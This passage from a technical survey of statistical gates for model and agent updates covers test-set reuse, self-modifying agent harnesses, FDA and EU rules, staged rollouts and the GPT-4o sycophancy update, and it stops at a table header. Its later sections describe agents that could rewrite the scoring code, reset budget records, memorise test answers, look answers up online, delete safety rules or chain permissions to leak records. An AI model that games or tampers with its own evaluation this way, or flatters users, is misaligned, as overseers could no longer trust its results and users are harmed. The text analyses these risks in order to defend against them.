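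They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, since two to four engineers can produce that many in one day at two seconds per label. Labels that take longer, such as most medical diagnoses, would require more labor.

### Fresh data or a hidden test set

The safest remedy is to freeze each candidate and then draw new cases to test it. The clinic can then give the old cases to the developer for training. The clinic must still divide its error budget among the releases, so 32 versions at the standard of ease.ml/ci would need 32 × 63,000 labels, or about two million.

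A hidden test set that returns only "pass" or "fail" needs 157,000 labels. The clinic fixes the maximum number of versions, collects enough labels to cover every possible history of passes and fails, and replaces the set after the last version. With its limit of 11%, an observed error rate of 8% and a 5% budget, it needs about 5,500 labels for ten versions, compared with 2,944 for each version if it collects fresh labels every time.

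The clinic can also replace the hidden set after the first approval. Every earlier result on the current set is then a rejection, so 32 versions have only 32 possible histories and 63,000 labels are enough. This works well when approvals are rare, but if every candidate passes, the clinic needs a new set each time. Each set also has its own chance of error, so a guarantee for the whole series has to divide the total allowed chance of error among the sets.

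Dwork and colleagues describe a general version, in which the hidden set is retired after the rarer result has occurred a chosen number of times. If the clinic retires it after the third approval, 32 versions have 5,488 possible histories, and the clinic needs about 89,000 labels.

### Reporting scores without wearing out the set

Developers often want a score as well as a verdict. Blum and Hardt's Ladder reports a new score only when a version beats the best reported score by more than a fixed step. Suppose the best reported error rate is 9% and the step is one percentage point. If the next version has an error rate of 8.4%, the Ladder repeats 9%. If the rate is 7.6%, the Ladder reports 8%, rounded to the nearest point. The reported error rate can fall by a full point at most 100 times, so the Ladder reveals little about the test data even after thousands of submissions.

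The Ladder algorithm's worst-case error grows only with the cube root of ln(k)/n, for k submissions and n labels. For a fixed number of submissions, reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 1,000 times as many labels. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduced this factor to about 300 by adding randomness.

Blum and Hardt propose a practical version that calculates the step from the data. It reports a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. Under the majority-vote attack with 4,000 labels, its scores stayed close to the truth, while those from Kaggle's usual method were far off. But they call this test "primarily heuristic" because it doesn't account for the developer's adaptation or the number of tests. A clinic could use it to give developers feedback, but needs another test for approvals.

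The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues protects the test set, or *holdout*, with random noise. For each version it proceeds as follows:

1. Compare the version's score on the training data with its score on the holdout.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, which also contains some noise, report the training score. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, report the holdout score plus noise and subtract one from an overfitting budget.
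4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single test case, so the developer can't fit the details of the test set. In the experiment with 10,000 useless attributes, this method gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy, though the estimate could be off by up to four points. When the simulation included 20 useful attributes, the analyst still found a good classifier.

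The proofs for these two methods require far more labels than a verdict alone. The table compares the methods for 32 versions, with an error of at most 0.01 and 99.99% confidence:

| Method | What the developer learns | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data for each version | Everything about past tests | 2 million |
| Hidden set, replaced after an approval | Pass or fail | 63,000 per set |
| Hidden set, replaced after three approvals | Pass or fail | 89,000 per set |
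| Hidden set, any history | Pass or fail | 157,000 |
| Ladder | Best score so far, rounded | About 36 million |
| Reusable holdout, overfitting budget of one | Training score, or holdout score with noise | Over 200 million |

The Ladder's requirement grows slowly with the number of submissions and falls below the hidden set's after about 16,000 versions, so the Ladder suits a public competition better than a clinic. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used much less noise. A deployer who also uses less noise has the support of encouraging simulations but loses the proof's guarantee.

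### Recycling error among the possible histories

Treating every history equally is wasteful, because most of them will never occur. With 15 versions there are 32,767 possible tests, and an equal division of 5% leaves 0.00015% for each. The 2022 procedure of Feng and colleagues recovers some of this loss:

1. Before the first test, the clinic gives every possible test a share of the 5%. It may give larger shares to the histories it considers likely.
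2. It tests each submitted version at the level for the history that has actually occurred, and reveals only the verdict.
3. After an approval, it passes that version's level on to later tests. In the experiments, 80% went to the next version, 80% of the remainder to the one after that, and so on until the next approval.

Three versions have seven possible tests, so equal shares are 0.71% each. If the first version passes, the second gets 0.71% + 0.8 × 0.71% = 1.29%. The third then gets 1.74% if the second also passes, or 0.83% if the second fails.

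A refinement accounts for how similar the versions are. If the second version is almost identical to a first one that failed, it will seldom pass, so testing it adds little risk. If the two versions are identical, the gate could raise the second level from 0.71% to 1.43%.

In a further refinement, the developer writes down in advance exactly how they would update the model if no test results were available. The gate builds these hypothetical models and evaluates them in secret. The more closely the real candidates resemble them, the smaller the correction for adaptive choices.

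Feng and colleagues prove that all three variants keep the family-wise error rate within the budget, whatever strategy the developer uses. This guarantee requires that the test cases be a random sample of the population and that each test be valid when used alone. In the simulation where the naive gate failed 75% of the time, all three stayed within the permitted 10%.

In another simulation, the developer retrained a model on growing data and tested up to 15 versions on the same 800 cases:

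| Procedure | Average number of approvals |
|---|---|
| Equal shares, no recycling | 2 |
| Recycling | 4.5 |
| Recycling, allowing for similar versions | 5 |
| Recycling, with a plan written in advance | 5.5 |

The final model had an average AUC of 0.80 with the written plan and 0.75 without recycling. Recycling alone accounts for most of the extra approvals, so a deployer could start with it and add the more complicated calculations later.

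Feng and colleagues also tried the procedure on intensive-care records, with a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. They tested 15 versions on the same 500 admissions. The procedures ranked in the same order, but the differences between them were smaller because the models improved quickly at first and then slowed down.

### Redrawing from a fixed pool

A deployer with a fixed collection of labelled cases can make a narrower claim without collecting new ones. In their image-classifier experiment, Wu and colleagues froze each candidate, then drew new random images from a fixed pool for each comparison. Every draw could pick any image in the pool, including one from an earlier test. The test is valid even if the developer has studied the whole pool, because nobody can predict which images will be drawn.

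The result applies only to the pool. Suppose the clinic has a pool of 10,000 labelled messages and a candidate has memorized them all. The candidate makes no errors on the pool but errs on 20% of new messages. However many times the clinic redrew from the pool, it would find no errors. It could correctly claim that the candidate is better on this benchmark, but not that it is better for patients.

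If running the model takes little compute, the clinic doesn't need redraws, because it can score all 10,000 messages once and know the exact error rate on the pool. Redraws are useful when each run takes a lot, as with an agent that works on a task for an hour. The clinic must make new draws for every candidate, since reusing an old sample brings back the original problem. TRUST, a gate for self-modifying agents, instead corrects for overlapping samples.

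### Choosing a remedy

A hidden test set with recycling makes the best use of scarce labels. A hospital that waits 30 months for diagnoses, for example, can't collect a new set for every update. But the population may change after the hospital collects the set, and no correction for reuse accounts for that. The hospital should therefore allow fewer versions to be tested on the set and give it a fixed expiry date, then retire it when it reaches either limit.

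The choice for frequent releases depends on how quickly labels arrive. The clinic receives about 30,000 messages a month, so with monthly updates it can label 3,000 fresh ones each time and has little reason to reuse old ones. With daily updates, it would have to label three times as many messages as it receives. Instead, it could reuse one hidden set for a month, label only the cases on which the models disagree, and give the set to the developer at the end of the month.

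When a developer has an incentive to pass, someone else should draw and label fresh cases after the developer has frozen the candidate. If the deployer has to reuse a set, it must count all submissions from the same company as one history, because *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* finds that the number of labels the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The procedure with a written plan is also safe here, because a developer who departs from the plan only makes approval harder.

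## Gates for agents that modify themselves

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor, to work on tasks. Developers surround the model with a *harness* of instructions, tools, memory and the code that controls its next step. Some agents now revise this harness themselves. After a batch of failed tasks, the agent proposes a change, such as a new rule in its instructions, and a gate accepts or rejects it. Other systems use the same process to let a program change how a model is trained.

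Such proposals are much easier to produce than a new medical model, so there can be many more of them. With a hidden test set that returns only "pass" or "fail", the clinic needed about 5,500 labels for ten versions, and the same formula gives about 117,000 for 300 versions. Even that would be too few for most agents, because the proposer usually sees which test tasks a candidate failed and can tailor the next candidate to them. An agent that edits code may also be able to edit the gate.

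### Keeping every change that scores higher

Most of these systems use a *greedy* gate, which keeps any change that scores higher on a small set of test tasks. Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the current agent, and the two get different results on 10 of 40 tasks. The candidate then has a 38% chance of scoring higher. Over a long run, a greedy gate therefore accepts many changes that don't improve the agent.

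*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this with small language models that solve school mathematics problems. Each round, a second model proposed one change to the agent's instructions, and the gate compared the versions on the same 40 problems every time. In the first experiment, the instructions contained a planted fault that the second model could remove. With the largest agent, the greedy gate accepted three changes per run on average, and 30% of them brought no improvement on separate problems. Accuracy rose by 54 percentage points on average but varied widely between runs.

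In the second experiment, the agent's answers varied at random and no large improvement was available. The greedy gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were not improvements. The smallest agent lost 4.9 points.

PACE replaces the greedy gate with a betting test on the problems that only one version solves. It bets half its money on each of these problems and accepts the candidate once it has 20 units. In the first experiment, it accepted only the one correct change, and the largest agent gained 74 points with little variation between runs. In the second, it accepted an average of less than one change per run.

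These results are due in large part to PACE's high threshold for accepting a candidate. Eight wins without a loss give 1.5⁸ ≈ 26 units, which is enough, but seven give only 17, which is not. On 40 problems, a candidate therefore has to lead by at least 20 percentage points, and repairing the planted fault easily achieved that. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average and the greedy gate gained 18.

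PACE limits the chance of a wrong approval to 5% for each candidate, not for the whole run. ZayxShawn argues that a correction across rounds is unnecessary, and found that one such correction sometimes missed the real improvement. But the 5% limit assumes that a useless candidate is no more likely to win than to lose on each problem where the versions differ. Reusing the same 40 problems can break this assumption if the proposer learns from them, and ZayxShawn relies on experiments rather than a proof to address that risk.

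### Freezing, testing and committing

Statistical Gödel Machines (SGM), which Wu and colleagues proposed in October 2025 and have since revised, put a limit on the whole run. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for learning systems, so SGM accepts statistical evidence instead. Each attempt has five steps:

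1. The proposer suggests changes and may screen them on development data.
2. The system freezes the chosen candidate, the current version, the score and the test.
3. It reserves part of the error budget before anyone sees a test result.
4. It compares the two versions on fresh cases. It installs the candidate only if the test passes and the files are the ones it tested.
5. It records the result and continues from whichever version is now in use.

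With a 5% budget, SGM has at least a 95% chance of accepting only changes that really improve the chosen score. BAC has to compare candidates with all earlier approved models because it allows small losses. SGM allows none, so it only needs to compare them with the current version, as long as the score and the population of tasks stay the same.

The numerical solver in Wu and colleagues' experiments approximates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals. Only the number of intervals changed, and the score was the share of 36 curves on which the error stayed within a tolerance. For each of two tolerances, they ran every rule 2,000 times, with 40 rounds each time. At the stricter tolerance of 10⁻⁴, no rule made a change that failed to improve the program.

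| Rule | Runs with a non-improving change, 10⁻³ | Curves solved, 10⁻³ | Comparisons, 10⁻³ | Curves solved, 10⁻⁴ | Comparisons, 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt after screening on eight tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 | 61.0% | 320 |
| Screen, then test each candidate at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 | 61.0% | 859 |
| Screen, then test within SGM's budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 | 61.0% | 1,021 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 | 33.3% | 0 |

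In 76.5% of runs, at least one change made the program worse. Screening alone still finished less than two points behind, with only a ninth of the comparisons. SGM's budget had no mistakes left to prevent, but it added 8% to the comparisons at the looser tolerance and 19% at the stricter one.

In Wu and colleagues' other experiment, the image classifier sorted pictures into 100 categories. In each round, three copies of the current classifier continued training at different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. One copy kept the old rate as a control. The best copy became the candidate if it beat both the current classifier and the control on development images.

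The first candidate gained 11.9 points on the confirmation images, so the system installed it and trained the next three copies from it. The second candidate, which failed its test, was 0.43 points better on the development images but 0.02 points worse on the confirmation images. In a final check on 12,804 unused images, the original classifier scored 65.4%, the accepted one 77.35% and the rejected one 77.39%. A greedy gate would have accepted the second candidate too, with almost no effect on the score.

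This run shows that the protocol works from proposal to installation and that testing can take much less computing time than training. Each confirmation took about half a minute, while training three copies took 70 minutes. With only two attempts, the run provides little evidence about long-term error rates. The proposers in both experiments were also very simple. One moved at random between settings and the other followed a fixed list of learning rates, so neither exploited information from the gate.

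### A checkpoint or a training procedure

The image experiment certified only a *checkpoint*, one trained model with fixed weights, and not the lower learning rate as a better way to train models in general. The difference matters when an agent changes its own training code, because the agent will use the new code again.

Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples. Suppose a new procedure produces a model with 80% accuracy half of the time and 70% the other half, while the old procedure always produces one with 77%. A test on thousands of images could correctly approve a lucky model with 80% accuracy. But the new procedure averages only 75%, so adopting it for future training would be a mistake. A procedure with a better average can also produce a bad model, so each new model would still need its own test.

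For a claim about a checkpoint, each observation compares two fixed models on one new example, while for a claim about a training procedure, each observation compares the results of two complete training runs. Wu and colleagues have 30 such pairs of runs from an older image experiment, with an average gain of 1.5 points, but they do not count the gain as certified. In the betting test, 30 pairs with this average could produce at most 1.6 units at any fixed stake, far short of the 20 required. Even if every pair showed exactly this gain, the test would need almost 200 pairs. An agent can therefore certify individual models far more often than changes to its training procedure.

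### Limiting the share of bad updates

Gao and colleagues designed TRUST, a gate for agents that revise their harness. It limits the *false evolution rate*, the expected share of accepted updates that are bad. An update is bad if it lowers the agent's true score by at least ε.

The budget rule keeps this rate below a limit q. Let B be the remaining budget, which starts at q, R the number of updates accepted so far, and ρ the fraction of the remaining budget that the gate spends in this round. Then

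*level of the test = ρ × B × (R + 1)*

*charge to the budget = level / (R + 1)*

In the experiments, q was 30% and each run had 30 rounds. Dividing q equally among the rounds gives each one percentage point. The level is 1% until the first approval, 2% until the second and 3% until the third.

If the gate accepts a bad update after accepting R others, the run will end with at least R + 1 accepted updates, so this one adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of accepted updates that are bad. The probability of accepting it is at most the level, so the expected addition is at most the charge. The charges never add up to more than q, so the expected final share is at most q, even if the tests aren't independent.

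A language model adjusts the spending based on information about the candidate and earlier rounds. The guarantee holds even if the model's assessment of a candidate is wrong, because the model sets the level before the test begins. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9% with these adjustments and 43.8% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How much reused examples flatter a candidate

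TRUST draws 40 test examples per round from a pool of 200 and puts them back afterwards. By the start of the tenth round, about 87% of the pool has appeared in a test. The proposer receives feedback on those examples, so its candidates may do better on them than on new ones.

To correct for this, the gate raises its acceptance threshold according to the probability that the next example is reused. It is set to treat a loss of ten points or more as unacceptable. With β = 0.01, the correction strength used in the main experiments, the guarantee on the false evolution rate depends on the assumption that a candidate exactly ten points worse on new tasks still appears at least eight points worse on reused ones.

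The assumption could fail when few examples have been used. One permitted edit adds up to three past cases to the agent's memory. In the second round, only 40 examples have been used, so storing the answers to three of them could raise the score on those 40 by up to 7.5 points. Once almost the whole pool has been used, three stored answers could add only about 1.5 points, which is within the allowance.

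Gao and colleagues also ran a stress test in which a greedy gate reused the same 20 examples in every round. The score on those examples rose by up to 24.4 points. The score on new questions was 5.1 points above its starting value after the first round, but 2.2 points below it by the tenth. The gap grew to about 27 points, or 2.7 per round. This setup was harsher than TRUST's, so the result doesn't show that the assumption failed in the main experiments, but it does make a fixed allowance of two points hard to trust.

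One update in this test stored a question about a Lady Gaga album. When a later question mentioned a Korean boy group's album, the agent retrieved this memory because of the word "album". The memory changed how the agent selected evidence and made it drop a source it needed. The agent still named the right company but cited the wrong evidence. Across the test questions, the score fell from 54.6% to 48.0%.

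The choice of β has a large effect. In one of the six test settings, the measured share of accepted updates that brought no improvement was 23% without the correction, 10% at β = 0.01 and 0% at β = 0.03. But the gain in score fell from 11.6 points at β = 0.01 to 7.1 at β = 0.03. Gao and colleagues give no method for choosing β from data. A deployer with enough examples should use fresh ones, or hide the pool from the proposer, instead of guessing how much reuse inflates a candidate's score.

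### What the benchmark comparison can support

The main experiments used questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), reading problems that involve calculation (DROP) and programming problems (APPS). They tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, on each benchmark, with five runs per combination and 300 separate test examples. The table shows averages over the six combinations. "Non-improving" means an accepted update did not raise the score on the test examples.

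| Gate | Final gain, in points | Non-improving share of accepted updates | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| SGM with Hoeffding's inequality | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| SGM with a Bernstein bound | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 14% |

TRUST had the highest average gain and almost none of the greedy gate's bad updates. But it led the greedy gate by only 1.2 points on average, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations. TRUST's clearest benefit is stability. Its largest fall from an earlier high averaged less than 0.1 points, compared with 5 points under the greedy gate. TRUST's 2.78% comes from only two of its 30 runs, and PACE's 1.1% from a single run, which is too few to tell which of them makes fewer mistakes.

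The size of the gains also depends on the initial harness, and Gao and colleagues planted weaknesses in every one. On HotpotQA, for example, they instructed the agent to answer every question with the first title in the supplied text. An agent without such obvious faults would have less to gain, and its real improvements would be harder to detect.

The low gains under SGM result more from the settings than from its limit on errors. With 40 examples, Hoeffding's formula requires an apparent gain of 32 points for approval in the first round and 52 in the last. PACE requires at least 20 points. For right-or-wrong scores, TRUST can approve its first update after five wins and 35 ties, an apparent gain of 12.5 points. It can do this because it uses a more efficient test and allows a loss of up to ten points. Wu and colleagues used stronger tests and far larger samples in their own experiments.

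TRUST's decisions depend heavily on that margin. In HotpotQA runs with DeepSeek, it accepted no updates when the margin was zero. With a margin of 15 points, 58% of the updates it accepted brought no improvement.

Even a ten-point margin allows large losses. Gao and colleagues illustrate the danger of a greedy gate with a programming agent that changed its instructions so that it would stop once its program would pass the first example. Its score rose by four points on the 40 validation problems but fell from 75.1% to 67.0% on the test problems. Neither this eight-point loss nor the seven-point loss from the Lady Gaga memory would count as bad under TRUST's definition. Since the gate compares each candidate only with the current agent, three such updates could lower the score by more than 20 points while the false evolution rate stayed at zero.

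### Preserving tasks that already work

An average can rise even though the agent gets worse at tasks it used to solve. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that selection by measured score can lead to both overfitting and forgetting. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, therefore measure failed and successful tasks separately. Their framework, also known as Safe Harness, uses the inequality

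*overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × δ*

Z is the current failure rate, and L is the amount that previously failed tasks add to the overall score. The average absolute change on previously successful tasks must be at most δ. Suppose the agent fails on 30% of tasks (Z = 0.30), a candidate adds nine points by fixing failures (L = 0.09), and δ is 0.10. In the worst case, every change on the other 70% of tasks is a loss, which lowers the overall score by seven points and leaves a net gain of two.

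The *Two-Gate* rule estimates both quantities and approves the candidate only if the guaranteed gain is still positive after allowing for measurement error. If the error probabilities of all the rounds add up to 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the total improvement is no smaller than the sum of these guaranteed gains. The rounds can depend on each other, but the deployer must collect new reference data after each approval.

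This caution eventually blocks all progress. Suppose every task counts as a success or a failure, δ is 0.05 and the rule subtracts another two percentage points for measurement error. Once the failure rate falls to about 6.7%, even a candidate that fixed every failure would not pass, because the rule subtracts the largest permitted loss on the other tasks. A second rule removes this ceiling by subtracting only the losses measured for each candidate. However, the remaining improvements are small, so they need precise measurement. In the analysis of this second rule, halving the distance to a perfect score roughly quadruples both the number of tasks needed and the number of repeated runs on each task.

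Cai and colleagues also used data-science programming problems to test why an agent might stop improving. The agent proposed 288 changes, but only two passed the gate, which used 48 validation problems. On separate problems, about a third of the changes appeared to meet the target of contributing at least five points through previously failed tasks while changing the others by at most 50 points on average. Further runs confirmed that one rejected change was at least 5.6 points better overall on a fixed set of problems.

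Most of the candidates that appeared to meet the target thus failed for lack of evidence. But meeting the target ensured an overall improvement only if the agent failed on more than 90% of tasks, so the gate was not necessarily wrong to reject them. A deployer whose agent has stalled can likewise run rejected candidates on extra tasks to decide whether to pay for a better proposer or for more testing.

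### When the agent produces its own evidence

An agent's changes to itself can affect the tasks it receives, the data it learns from and the tests it takes. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that most theorems about learning assume these come from outside the agent. When that assumption fails, the agent may still improve, but the theorems no longer guarantee it.

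Sengupta's system, SEA, leaves the language model unchanged and lets the agent adjust only its harness and how often it uses each of several short strategy instructions. Every change must pass an anytime-valid gate, which records its decision and how much of a fixed error budget it used. The gate for harness changes builds on SGM. Sengupta conjectures but does not prove that the guarantees hold when the agent influences its own data.

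A gate is also limited to choosing among things the model can already do. To find better candidates, SEA lets the agent write its own tests from the description of a software bug. SEA allows a test only if the unrepaired program fails it. These tests guide the search, while the official tests stay hidden until the end.

On 52 real software problems, the system's additions raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each figure comes from a single run, so the results are only modest evidence for guided search. They are no evidence for the gate for harness changes, because Sengupta left it out of these runs when it took too long.

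### Preventing any bad change or limiting their share

These designs differ in how many mistakes they allow. Sengupta favors limiting the chance of accepting even one bad change because he regards accepting an edit as irreversible. Wu and colleagues qualify this, noting that a developer can often restore an old checkpoint but can't recover the computing time already spent or the opportunities missed on another path. Gao and colleagues reply that a limit as strict as Sengupta's blocks useful updates.

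In short runs, the two kinds of limit hardly differ. A family-wise budget of 30%, divided equally among 30 rounds, would set each test's level at 1%. TRUST's default rule also sets it at 1% until the first approval, and at only 2% between the first and second. In the benchmark comparison, sample size, margin and the choice of test mattered far more than the kind of limit.

The difference grows in longer runs. With a 5% budget and 300 proposals, splitting the family-wise budget equally requires each bet to reach 6,000 units. Under the default rule for limiting the share of approvals that are wrong, the threshold after 20 approvals would be about 290. Since the money in a successful bet grows exponentially, the lower threshold reduces the number of test cases needed by only about a third. An agent that lacks enough evidence to meet the stricter limit will often lack enough for the looser one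 too.

The looser limit also holds only on average. A false evolution rate of 30% could mean that three runs in ten contain only bad updates, and a deployer who runs a single agent can't average over many runs.

As with the clinic's updates, the looser limit suits changes that staff can easily undo, which for an agent means changes to wording or memory. A family-wise limit, or approval by a person, is better for new permissions, changes to training code and anything that affects how the agent proposes further changes.

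### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

All the guarantees assume that the agent can't change the test. An agent with access to the scoring code could make every candidate pass. With access to the test tasks, it could store the answers. It could also reset the record of past attempts. SGM's open-ended schedule runs its first test at the 2.5% level, so an agent that reset the record before each of 20 tests would raise the bound on the chance of accepting a bad change from 5% to 50%.

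Wu and colleagues place the scoring code, the test data, the test itself and the budget records in a *protected verification layer* that candidates cannot bypass or rewrite. Their theorem assumes that this layer works correctly. In practice, the gate should run under a separate account, preferably on a separate machine, and the agent should have no permission to write to it. Only the gate should be able to install a new version, because otherwise the agent could ignore a rejection.

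A protected gate can still receive a misleading score. If a candidate finds the answers online during the test, statistical analysis won't reveal the cheating, because the score really is high. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lists this and the removal of safety restrictions among the risks of letting an agent edit its harness. Its safeguards include isolated test environments, limited network access for the proposer, a check that rejects edits outside the harness, and a search of the test records for signs of cheating. It also recommends reviewing the evolved code before use.

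Sometimes the scoring code is wrong and needs to change. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that allows such edits only when the local score disagrees with real-world results. It distinguishes edits that define a correct answer from edits that only guide the agent. A deployer who permits the first kind should have a person approve them and then retest the current agent, because results under the old score don't show how the agent performs under the new one. The guarantee that performance never falls also stops holding after such an edit.

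### Harms that the benchmark does not score

A gate that measures correct answers can't detect harm that leaves the answers correct. Suppose an agent that sorts a clinic's messages shortens its own instructions to save time and deletes a rule against sending patients' names to outside services. If the benchmark checks only whether each message is urgent, the score stays the same or improves. More test messages would only increase the statistical confidence in the approval. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses, and ZayxShawn makes a similar point about improvements that the test set does not cover.

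Harm can also come from a combination of changes. One update might let the agent read patient records, and a later one might let it send email. Each could pass its test, but together they would let the agent leak records. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) argues that treating an update as a single unit hides which of its lasting changes matter for safety. A review should therefore cover everything the new version can do, including permissions it gained in earlier rounds.

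The clinic can guard against some of these dangers without a statistical test. It can forbid new permissions outright, or have a program check that the rule about patients' names is still there. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls for such fixed safety conditions, along with tests that earlier tasks still work, trial releases to a few users and a way to return to an earlier version.

Other harms need their own scores and limits. To show that the agent leaks a name in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the clinic would need about 30,000 independent test cases without a leak, and it would have to repeat the test for each candidate that might affect this behavior. If each case takes the agent a minute, each test takes about three weeks on one machine. If the agent proposes changes every hour, denying it access to outside services is far more practical.

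## Using a gate in medicine, online services and AI laboratories

A maker of medical software can agree on its update rules with a regulator years in advance, while a website operator can try an update on live users and withdraw it the same afternoon. Both can use a real upper bound on risk, but neither is required to. The practice at AI laboratories is harder to judge from outside. In two well-documented decisions, OpenAI published its test results but no numerical limit that the model had to meet.

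### What the FDA asks for before an update

In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA suggested that a manufacturer could describe future changes to a product before it went on sale. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, and the manufacturer's description is now called a *predetermined change control plan*. Once the FDA authorizes a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again for each one.

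The FDA issued draft guidance on predetermined change control plans in April 2023 and a final version that largely kept to the draft on 4 December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024). The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), dates from August 2025. It covers all three routes to the American market: full approval for the riskiest devices, clearance for devices that resemble one already on sale, and a separate route for new kinds of device with lower risk (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). It also explains when a change still needs a new application.

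According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact. The table gives invented examples of each part for ContaCT, the program that looks for blocked vessels in brain scans.

| Part of the plan | A possible entry for ContaCT | What a risk-bounding gate would add |
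|---|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Retrain on scans from more hospitals, with the same inputs and purpose | A maximum number of candidates |
| Method | Test each version on new scans that specialists have labelled | The formula for the bound, the margins and the error level of each test |
| Impact assessment | Missed blockages delay treatment, and false alarms take up specialists' time | A separate margin for each kind of error |

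None of the three parts is an error budget. A manufacturer could fill them all in and still test every update separately at the 5% level, and the chance of at least one bad approval would grow with each release. The plan restricts what can change, which rules out many dangerous updates before any test, but it does not by itself limit how often a permitted kind of change goes wrong.

Adding a budget would be feasible for a product like ContaCT, but each update would need more test scans. Suppose the plan allows sensitivity to fall by at most five points from the original 87%, so the lower bound on a candidate's sensitivity must exceed 82%. If a retrained version again catches 87% of blockages, it needs about 160 scans with a blockage to pass at the 5% level, by the usual bell-curve approximation. If ten updates split the 5% equally, each needs about 390. Blockages are uncommon, so collecting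 the extra 230 scans at a small group of hospitals could delay an update by months.

In its description of the joint project with the University of California, San Francisco, the FDA wrote that it had discussed change control plans only at a high level, and that recommendations on how to evaluate performance under them were an important next step. The project later produced statistical methods, including the procedure that recycles error among the possible histories of one test set. But the 2025 guidance consists of recommendations, and a manufacturer that wants a budget across updates has to propose one itself.

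### The European rule on planned changes

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach. High-risk systems, which include many medical devices, must pass an assessment against the law's requirements before they are sold, and again if the provider later makes a *substantial modification*. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43 does not count changes to the system and its performance as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

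The documentation must also explain the technical measures that keep the system compliant as it changes. A gate would be a natural way to meet this requirement, since it turns "the system will stay accurate" into a numerical rule. But Article 43 does not require an upper confidence bound or a limit on mistakes across a series of updates. A provider could describe its changes in detail and still compare each version only with the previous one, which would allow bio-creep.

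American and European rules therefore both give a manufacturer a reason to plan its test in writing before it has a candidate update, and every bound in this field depends on that condition. The manufacturer and whoever reviews the plan still decide how strict the test is.

### Staged rollout of an online service

Many outcomes in online services arrive within hours, much sooner than in medicine, so these services can use a *staged rollout*. The service gives the candidate to a random 1% of users, compares them with a control group that keeps the current model, and then either gives the candidate to more users or withdraws it.

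Suppose an online shop has an assistant that handles a million conversations a day. A conversation fails if the customer has to contact a person afterwards, which happens 5% of the time with the current model. The shop will accept an increase of at most half a percentage point. It matches each conversation under the candidate with one from the control group and runs two betting tests on the differences:

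- The *reversal test* bets that the candidate is more than half a point worse. If it reaches 20 units, the shop takes the candidate back.
- The *promotion test* bets that the candidate is less than half a point worse. If it reaches 20 units, the shop moves to the next stage.

Because both tests are valid at any time, the shop can check them after every conversation.

Suppose first that the candidate is bad and fails in 8% of conversations. With a well-chosen stake, the reversal test reaches 20 units after about 1,200 pairs. This takes under three hours, because the candidate handles 10,000 conversations a day at a 1% share. By then the candidate has caused about 35 failures that the current model would have avoided. If the shop had released it to everyone, it would have caused 30,000 such failures a day.

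If the candidate is exactly as good as the current model, the promotion test needs about 23,000 pairs, or more than two days at 1%. The shop needs twenty times as much evidence to clear a harmless candidate as to catch a harmful one, because a half-point difference is much harder to measure than a three-point one. This tempts teams to run only the reversal test and promote any candidate that doesn't trigger it. Such a rollout has no upper bound on risk, so a candidate that is one point worse could easily get through.

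The shop should assign users to groups and count only one conversation per user, because ten complaints from one angry customer are not ten independent observations. It should run each stage for at least a full week, even if a test reaches 20 units on the first morning, because weekend customers may ask different questions. It also needs a deadline, because neither test may ever finish if the candidate is almost exactly half a point worse. If the deadline passes without a result, the shop should keep the current model.

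The shop can require a candidate to pass promotion tests on several scores without making a bad approval more likely, but each added reversal test raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent reversal tests at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The shop can divide the 5% among the tests, or accept an occasional needless reversal for the sake of speed.

No test helps if the service measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI found in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time.

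### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

The update made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to approve the update.

By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training process separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had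 limited sycophancy.

The combined model then went through four kinds of check:

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
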